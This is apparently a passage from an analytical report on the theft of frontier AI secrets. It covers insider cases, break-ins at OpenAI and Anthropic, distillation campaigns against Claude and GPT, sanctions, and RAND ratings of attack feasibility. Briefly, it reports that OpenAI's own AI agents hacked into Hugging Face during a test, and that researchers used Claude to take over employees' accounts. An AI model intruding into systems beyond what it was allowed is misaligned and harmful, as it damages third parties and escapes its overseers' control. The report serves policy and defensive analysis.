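Prosecutors say Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. If so, OpenAI caught this device quickly, but only after weeks of recording. At least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also say he photographed a document with the terms of a deal and repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI AI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI firm. A member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

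The motive is unclear. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that prosecutors wrote in October that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Information about a company's negotiations can be valuable to someone who has no use for its technology. For example, if a recording helped a customer negotiate 2% off a contract worth $1 billion, it would save that customer $20 million, however far behind the customer was in AI. The formula leaves out this kind of gain because it values a theft mainly by the head start it gives.

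Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee. Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that on 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." A week earlier, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. At the hearing, however, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The two statements may be compatible, because an engineer can have confidential material for legitimate reasons.

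Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, said after the hearing that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Defence lawyers had earlier described Alfozan as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Prosecutors said in October that their investigation might lead to further serious charges.

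### Intrusions, and warnings from OpenAI's staff

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. If so, any employee could have obtained the same information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about the risk that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the hack.

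Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that other OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The sources said the company kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. According to three of the sources, employees often modified the tools used to stress-test new models, and the changes were not always checked for security problems.

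OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the main repository did not contain model weights or critical details of its models. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security.

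The critics are anonymous and may have grievances, but outsiders have confirmed part of what they said. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to help them take over several OpenAI employees' accounts and got into the main repository. They needed less than 72 hours, reported the flaws to OpenAI and received a $6,500 reward, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack took at most nine person-days, less than the several weeks that RAND's OC2 class allows one professional, although the Hacktron team may have been unusually skilled. The break-in does not contradict OpenAI's claim that the most sensitive material is elsewhere.

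AI also makes large amounts of stolen material more useful. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now search it. A person would need four working weeks to listen to 160 hours of recorded meetings, whereas transcription software can quickly turn them into text that a model can search for valuable passages. Theft therefore takes less work, and thieves can use what they stole sooner.

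Intruders seem to have gained less in other cases. In May 2026 malware from an attack on another developer's software infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. OpenAI said the attackers copied a limited amount of login information from its code repositories and did not compromise any intellectual property. In October the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had gained access to Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user records. Both AI companies had an interest in playing down the damage, while Cathedral stood to benefit from a dramatic story.

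In 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face during a test. The intruders were not people, so neither the offer of money nor the threat of prison could have affected what they did.

### Lawsuits over people who change employers

Companies also make accusations in civil lawsuits. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar claim when it sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. These are allegations, and a company that has lost staff to a competitor has a reason to sue even on weak evidence, because a lawsuit may discourage others from leaving.

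In such disputes the new employer may never have asked for the files. An employee might take them to do well in the new job or to keep a record of past work. The employer pays for the person's skills and gets the files at no extra cost, but risks a lawsuit. A careful employer would tell new staff to bring no files, since the most useful knowledge is often what they remember.

### What a caught insider loses

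Ding faced up to 70 years on seven trade-secret counts, ten for each, and received less than one year. The possible sentence depends heavily on which offence prosecutors can prove.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum per count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret, with intent or knowledge that it would benefit a foreign government | 15 years, $5 million | Judge dismissed Ding's seven counts; appeal pending |
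| Theft of trade secrets | Theft of a trade secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner | 10 years, $250,000 | Ding received one day less than a year; appeal pending |
| Interception of conversations | Deliberate use of a device to record people unlawfully, or an attempt | 5 years, $250,000 | Alfozan awaits trial |

An insider who works for a start-up or for personal gain faces a much lower maximum sentence than one whom prosecutors can link to a foreign state. The American sentencing guidelines recommended only zero to six months for Ding, and Chhabria imposed a longer sentence because he thought this range did not reflect the seriousness of the crime. The guidelines base sentences for theft largely on the victim's financial loss, so a thief who fails to use the secrets may receive a fairly short sentence.

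Ding's fine and restitution totaled about $191,500 or $214,000, depending on which report of the fine is correct. Either sum is about 13 or 14 months of his pay from a Chinese firm, which press reports gave as $14,800 a month. His other losses are probably larger. His lawyers said he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States.

Punishment also came slowly. Prosecutors charged Ding 22 months after the first known upload, and the court sentenced him another 30 months later. A follower that received useful secrets in May 2022 would have had them for 22 months before prosecutors acted, which is longer than any of the recent estimates of the lag in AI.

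Some insiders leave the country before anyone can arrest them. Prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of giving Saudi Arabia information about its critics. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, received 42 months in prison after a trial in which prosecutors said he had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so the threat of prison does little to deter an insider who expects to get there before being arrested.

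### What makes insiders more or less willing

An employee who thinks only about money would want to be paid at least

minimum payment = q × F

where q is now the chance that the employee gets caught and F is the employee's own loss. Suppose that an engineer would lose $3 million in future earnings and $4 million in shares that the employer could cancel, and would pay $1 million to avoid prison. F is then $8 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the engineer would want at least $2 million. These numbers are invented, and most employees would probably refuse at any price because they think leaking is wrong.

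Insiders have worked for much less. Ding's reported pay was about $178,000 a year, which would be enough for the engineer in the example only if the chance of getting caught was about 2%. The adhesives engineer at Avery Dennison received $20,000 a year. Such people probably expect not to get caught, or hope for something other than the payment, as Ding hoped for a company of his own.

#### Shares and public listings

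Shares can discourage leaking, but the threat of losing them is probably a stronger deterrent than a fall in the share price. OpenAI and Anthropic may each seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they go public. If a leak cut the value of such a company by 1%, or $10 billion, an engineer with $4 million in shares would lose only $40,000. If the company had the right to cancel the shares, the engineer could lose all $4 million.

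A public listing may weaken that threat, because employees can then sell shares more easily. If the engineer in the example sold all their shares, F would fall from $8 million to $4 million and the minimum payment from $2 million to $1 million. But someone who has just become rich has less need of a bribe, so a listing could make employees either more or less willing to accept one. It would also make it easier for employees to resign, and people who are about to leave have a reason to take files with them. According to court filings, Alfozan was interested in moving back to Saudi Arabia after OpenAI's listing.

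Competition and the planned listings may also make companies slower to improve security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Extra controls delay research, which is a problem for a company that wants to impress investors. If he is right, financial pressure makes the companies' secrets more valuable and also keeps them easier to reach.

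#### Fast hiring and recruitment from abroad

The leading companies have quickly added thousands of employees, which gives anyone who wants their secrets more chances to place or recruit an insider. But Ding had already worked at Google for three years when he began to upload files, and Alfozan had been at OpenAI for about 14 months when he allegedly made the recordings. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insider risks, says that checking people's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the timing in both cases supports it.

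Both men also had opportunities abroad. A Chinese start-up offered Ding a senior post, and China's government also offered incentives for talent to come, such as the Shanghai programme to which he lawfully applied. A foreign recruiter can make an attractive, legal job offer without mentioning secrets and let the candidate decide what to bring. This takes the recruiter little effort and leaves prosecutors without clear evidence of a request.

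Several Trump administration officials have said that AI companies weaken their security by employing Chinese nationals. But much of the world's top AI talent comes from China, so a company that refused to hire Chinese nationals would turn away many loyal and skilled people. Some of them would go to its competitors, who would gain their skills lawfully and might catch up faster.

#### Coercion

Not every leak is motivated by money. OpenAI's security training includes a story about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground by regularly bringing a child there. The company also warns of outsiders who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce employees. These are training scenarios, not recorded incidents at OpenAI. Randy Watt, a security consultant, says attackers may also look for personal secrets to use for blackmail.

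Neither the case against Ding nor the one against Alfozan includes a public claim of coercion. This is weak evidence that coercion is rare, because blackmail victims have good reason to stay silent. Someone under threat does not weigh a payment against a penalty as the formula assumes, and higher salaries would not help. Longer prison sentences might give a blackmailer more power over an employee who has already leaked something.

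#### Conscience and whistleblower law

The people who described OpenAI's security to Reuters told the public about its weaknesses, but also told potential attackers where the company had kept its code and research notes. They said staff had complained internally for years. Employees who trust the internal channels have less reason to go to the press, so a company can reduce this kind of leak by acting on complaints.

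The law protects only some disclosures. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under US trade-secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It does not cover telling a journalist or an outside researcher, and it may not cover much of what worries AI safety researchers, because that may be legal. California's frontier AI law of 2025 goes further by forbidding developers to retaliate against certain employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to superiors.

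Stronger protection of this kind could reduce leaks to the press, because employees could raise concerns with someone who can investigate and has no reason to publish technical details. It would have little effect on people who sell secrets. If employees cannot tell which disclosures are lawful, tougher prosecution might silence those with honest concerns but would not deter those who expect never to get caught.

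### Who is missing from the record

The known cases involve people who got caught, and careless people are easier to catch. Ding put stolen Google files on a Google cloud service and told investors that he could copy Google's technology. According to The Korea Times, investigators in the Alfozan case found an unattended bag that held his identification and a second recording device. An insider who memorises a method and explains it at a dinner abroad leaves much less evidence.

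Suppose there are ten careless insiders and ten careful ones, and that half of the careless ones get caught but only one in twenty of the careful ones. On average, the record will contain ten careless insiders for every careful one, so about 91% of the people in it will be careless even though only half of all insiders are. The record is therefore poor evidence that insiders are usually clumsy, or that what they take is usually of little use.

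Prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue. Haoyang Yu, an engineer born in China and a US citizen, faced 21 federal charges over microchip designs from his former employer, Analog Devices. He was acquitted of all but one and was sentenced in 2023 to six months in prison for possessing a stolen design, according to The Lexington Observer's *Lexington residents outraged at sentencing in trade secrets case marred by bias* (2023). His lawyers said similar disputes usually end quickly in civil court. The judge refused to dismiss the case but agreed that there had been "implicit bias". If investigators look harder at people with ties to China, the record will overstate the share of thefts those people commit and understate the share committed by people who take files to another American company.

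Some accusations concern other countries. In the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors announced charges against three engineers over secrets from Google and other firms, and alleged that confidential data had gone to Iran.

The record is probably more complete for weights than for insights, because copying terabytes of data is harder to hide than repeating a sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 cases described by companies or prosecutors has changed that. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed weights, and Hacktron's researchers gained access to code. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that weights are stolen less often than know-how. It is weaker evidence about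 the most capable states, which could hide a large transfer better than an engineer could and would have no reason to reveal the stolen model.

Estimates of how many insiders remain undetected are mostly opinion. Watt said "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no data, and his firm sells security assessments. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said on a podcast he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. He has first-hand experience of both, but the article gives no evidence for his figure, and he has called for mandatory background checks and tighter hiring rules.

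His claim does not require many spies. Among the roughly 1,000 employees who Dean thought had broad access to algorithmic insights, a 90% chance of at least one spy would follow if each had a 0.23% chance of being one, because

1 − 0.9977¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

That would mean between two and three spies on average. The calculation assumes that employees are independent, and it is not evidence for the 0.23% figure. A spy on the staff may also lack access to anything valuable, or may be waiting for something better to steal.

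## Distillation campaigns through public access

When a developer sells access to its model, rivals can distil it by training their own models on its answers, without a spy or a break-in. The leading American developers forbid competitors to do this, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In 2026 the American government accused six Chinese developers of distilling models on a very large scale despite these restrictions.

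### How a model learns from another model's answers

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives the model its basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training then improves its performance on particular tasks. Distillation from a competitor mostly helps with post-training, by supplying examples that a developer might otherwise have to pay people to write and check.

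Suppose a follower wants its model to repair faulty software. It sends 100,000 faulty programs to a stronger model, the "teacher", and collects the repairs along with any explanations. It then trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce them. For each answer, training reduces the quantity

loss = −[ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(token n)]

where P is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, based on the question and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at repairing programs outside the set. Explanations make the examples more useful, because they show how to reach the answer.

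In its original sense, distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone, but customers normally see only the text. Someone who stole the weights could compute the probabilities and use them to train a better student with fewer prompts.

The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The student makes the attempts, and the teacher provides the tasks or grades the results.

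### Why it costs less than breaking in

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, these would cost $40,000. He also thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1 million at the same price. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research computing in roughly a year, so even a price five times as high would have added little to its costs.

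In the formula for the gain from theft, distillation has a low cost C, a short delay d and a high chance p of yielding something useful. The penalty F has also been low. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. A developer that catches a rival can close its accounts and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected. By contrast, an intruder who fails may get nothing and still face prosecution. However, a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to become better than the model it imitates.

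### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, is the most detailed account of such campaigns. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, in a letter to two senators that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to The Standard's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), that campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. All these figures come from Anthropic.

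| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a model's answers quickly lose value to a distiller once a newer model is available, much as stolen weights stay useful for only a limited time. DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid such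 topics.

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the three companies' exchanges with Claude. Ho's figure for MiniMax works out to about 7,700 tokens per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long, it obtained about 1.2 billion tokens from Claude, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. It may have collected far more elsewhere. In February, OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

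The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns (PBS, 2026). He said the campaigns allowed foreign developers to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But he also acknowledged that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

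In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. By mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

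The agencies also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the omission may be small, since a few billion tokens can cost well under $100,000. They may instead mean the enormous sum American companies spent to build the models that produced them, but DeepSeek did not pay that.

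The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI allows anyone to download, so the number of models listed is a poor measure of unauthorised copying.

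The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was among Anthropic's latest models in June, and on 3 August *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) was already discussing K3's release. Moonshot would therefore have had to add the data late in training, which is plausible for post-training but not for most of pretraining. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) reports that Moonshot denies K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in its architecture. K3 could have benefited from both, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

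### China's reply and the state of the evidence

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "baseless" (GMA Network) and "pure slander" (PC Gamer). American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as part of a new round of technology controls that reflects American unease about China's progress.

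Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to competitors who use it without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot released K2.5 as an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic restricts who may use Claude and for what. Anthropic's own use of other people's work is also in dispute. Music publishers are suing it for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and it defends the copying as fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

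Anthropic is the only source for the numbers of exchanges and accounts, and for most of the links between those accounts and particular companies. It says it matched technical records to staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that industry partners in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms. But it has not published those records, and it has an interest in the outcome, having asked Congress to penalise the companies and close loopholes in chip controls. The agencies state their conclusions without giving the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from the AI companies.

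The best evidence that does not come from the accusers is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. The documents describe companies and universities using the outputs of American models to train domestic ones, The Straits Times reports, with encouragement from Beijing, which wants cheaper AI for manufacturing. The review makes it very likely that the practice is widespread, but it does not confirm Anthropic's counts or show that the leading developers owe their best models to distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged after the April memorandum that the public record did not yet show how important distillation was to any particular laboratory.

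### How much distillation helps

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
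| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student models keep most of R1's ability, but the smallest loses much of it. On GPQA, where guessing among four answers scores about 25%, the smallest student scores only about 9 points above chance, while R1 scores more than 46 points above it. The same student looks like a fairly good copy of R1 on MATH, so a developer could choose a benchmark that makes distillation seem more successful than it was.

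Estimates of the computing power saved depend on the benchmark in the same way. Ho finds that distillation reduced the pretraining computing needed several-fold for GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more for MATH. Ho also tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a wide range of tasks, but the evidence for this is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are probably distilled too, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

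DeepSeek's results may also overstate what an outsider can achieve. DeepSeek had all of R1's written reasoning, whereas developers of closed models may hide their models' reasoning from customers. Examples alone also do not produce a strong reasoning model. Ho notes that a developer probably still needs to build its own reinforcement learning environments and pay for extensive trial and error, so distillation does not remove the need for chips and skilled engineers.

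If distillation cuts the computing a follower needs for a given capability to a third, a rough calculation suggests that the lag L shrinks by about six months. This assumes that the follower's computing power grows threefold a year and that better methods also cut the computing needed to a third each year. Together these multiply its effective computing power by nine in a year, or by three in six months. The six-month estimate is probably too high, because most of the benefit of distillation is in post-training.

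### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A follower that can distil a model has less to gain from stealing it. In the invented example used to illustrate theft, each month of head start is worth $75 million, and a follower ten months behind would make a net gain of $415 million by stealing the model. If distillation cut the lag to four months, the follower would lose $35 million by stealing it.

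Several of the accused companies release open-weight models, so the skills they copy from Claude or GPT also reach anyone with the hardware to run those models. Just Security warns of a "distillation cascade" in which copied capabilities spread to other Chinese laboratories and on to the military. This spread may be bad for American security, but it also reduces the value of stealing the original models.

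Distillation is a poor substitute for some other kinds of theft. It does not reveal how a laboratory trained its model, what it plans to release or which experiments failed. The follower also needs to be able to query the model, so distillation cannot copy an internal model that only the laboratory's staff use.

#### What happens when access closes

Access became harder in the second half of 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. The three agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. They also suggested switching such users to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security. A rival that cannot trust the answers has to spend more on checking them and may save less time by using them. But a company that suspects the wrong people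 will give paying customers a worse product.

Chinese developers lost some of their computing power at about the same time. Since 19 November, an American rule has covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably affect some developers sooner, because they disrupt post-training for intermediate releases. He said limits on computing would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source expected the new limits to delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

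Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to at least six, so the change alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. In the example, the extra lag makes theft worth $225 million more, if Moonshot can find the chips to use what it steals.

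Some of the demand has already shifted to chat records. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying records of other people's conversations with American models. This trade makes the records more valuable, so companies that store them for customers may become more attractive targets for intruders and corrupt employees.

Insiders at a leading laboratory could give a rival material that customers can no longer obtain, such as the model's full reasoning. Stolen weights would be even more useful, because the rival could generate as much training data as its chips allow, and the laboratory could not close its account or alter the model's answers.

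No company is publicly known to have turned to intrusion after losing access to a model. A follower might instead distil a weaker open-weight model or spend more on its own research. Still, a laboratory that closes off public access should expect its weights and staff to be targeted more often, and may need to tighten its security at the same time.

### Sanctions and bills

In the April memorandum, the administration promised to share information with AI companies and help them defend their models. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but imposed no penalty. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the government should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anthropic also links the two, because a developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

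Congress is considering a law aimed specifically at distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify attackers who had extracted American models' capabilities and anyone who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their property. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the act in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

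Just Security regards the president's discretion as an advantage, because he could withhold sanctions in return for a promise to stop. It also recognises that sanctions would burden American companies, since cloud providers would have to screen their customers and firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models could face difficult legal questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to share information about distillation, but uncertainty about competition law limits what they exchange.

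So far, the US government has mostly just threatened penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. According to The Standard, the Commerce Department had already held off blacklisting DeepSeek on wider security grounds, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations to contain its AI industry.

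Penalties may also influence whether a company distils or steals. A report by the House committee on China calls for the government to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If distillation carried the same penalty as stealing weights, a company would have less reason to limit itself to distillation. A company already under the heaviest sanctions might face no further penalty for theft. In the example with a four-month lag, removing the expected penalty of $100 million turns a $35 million loss from theft into a $65 million gain. Penalties for distillation are less likely to encourage theft if they are clearly lighter than those for stealing weights, and if the government lifts them when the copying stops.

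## Expert assessments of what theft costs and how well laboratories are defended

A follower that can no longer query a leader's model has to consider riskier methods. Their appeal depends on the cost of an operation (C in the formula) and its probability of success (p). Nobody has measured either for an AI laboratory. The best substitutes are two RAND studies, one on model weights and one on insights, in which security specialists judged what different attackers could do.

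### How the experts made their ratings

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study of model weights. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government specialists in national security. RAND listed an attack method if it found evidence that someone had used the method, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public. It also included some methods, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge.

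This produced 38 methods. The researchers scored each one from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each of the five attacker classes. The score is roughly the chance that a single operation could carry out the method against an average technology company with basic defences (SL1), so a leading laboratory should be harder to attack. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them.

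These scores therefore cannot be used as values of p. A theft usually takes several steps, and if three steps are needed and each has a 60% chance of success, the whole operation has only a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance. But a state can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of at least one success.

The scores are the researchers' estimates of the centre of expert opinion rather than true averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The researchers overruled any expert who called a method infeasible for a class of attackers that had already used it.

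Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the study of insights in July 2026, but its ratings come from a May 2025 workshop with 20 specialists, half of whom contributed remotely in their own time. The specialists answered yes or no on whether each of 44 methods was feasible for each attacker class, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a five-point score. They then compared these scores with similar ones for defences to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

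A score built from yes-or-no answers mainly shows how many experts thought a method feasible. If all 20 think a method might work one time in ten, they may all say yes and give it a top score. The study also describes its ratings as binary in one chapter and as a scale from 1 to 5 in another. It refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject and contains no scores.

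### What the ratings show

The experts in both studies regarded insiders as a major risk. They agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. Eight of the 38 attack methods in the 2024 study seemed out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for the two most capable classes of attacker, so a company that prepares only for criminals could fail to defend against all eight.

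At the other extreme, the 2026 panel rated several ways of obtaining insights as feasible even for a lone amateur with $1,000. These methods rely on the defender's carelessness, so they take little skill. C can therefore be close to zero for a badly run laboratory.

RAND warns that its scores may be too low for states. The experts could not rate methods they did not know about, and states keep most of their successes secret. States can also afford many attempts. By one estimate cited in the study, North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in hacking. Spending that much in a year would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at their upper limit of $10 million each. The study also assumed that a frontier model's size makes copying easier to notice, but some later research suggests that weights may be easier to move than the study assumed.

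The ratings could also be too high, because security specialists spend their careers thinking about attacks and some of them sell protection. Without a confirmed theft of weights, nobody can check their judgement against real cases. The ratings are more reliable for comparing attackers and routes than for estimating the odds of a particular theft, and they are least reliable for the major states that laboratories worry about most.

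### Why people are the weak point for insights

The 2026 panel consistently ranked spying through people as the top threat to insights. Software can let staff use weights without being able to copy them, but researchers have to understand an idea to work with it. They also meet competitors at conferences and work in a culture that values openness, where a spy's question may sound just like a curious colleague's.

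The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is to divide secrets into compartments and give each person access only to the ones they need. They illustrate this with an invented company whose training team has found a method that saves a lot of computing power. A colleague who chooses training data needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data, but not how the method works. The table shows what an intruder would learn about the method at each security level by taking over that colleague's account.

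| Level | How the colleague gets the information | What the intruder learns |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | She reads the training team's files, which are open to all staff | The whole method |
| SL2 | The head of the training team sends her a summary | The summary |
| SL3 | A member of the training team prepares a summary and sends it through a monitored channel | The summary, and further requests may raise an alarm |
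| SL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark | The summary, which investigators can trace to her if it leaks |
| SL5 | Two people carry the summary between separate secure buildings | The summary, with no digital connection to the method |

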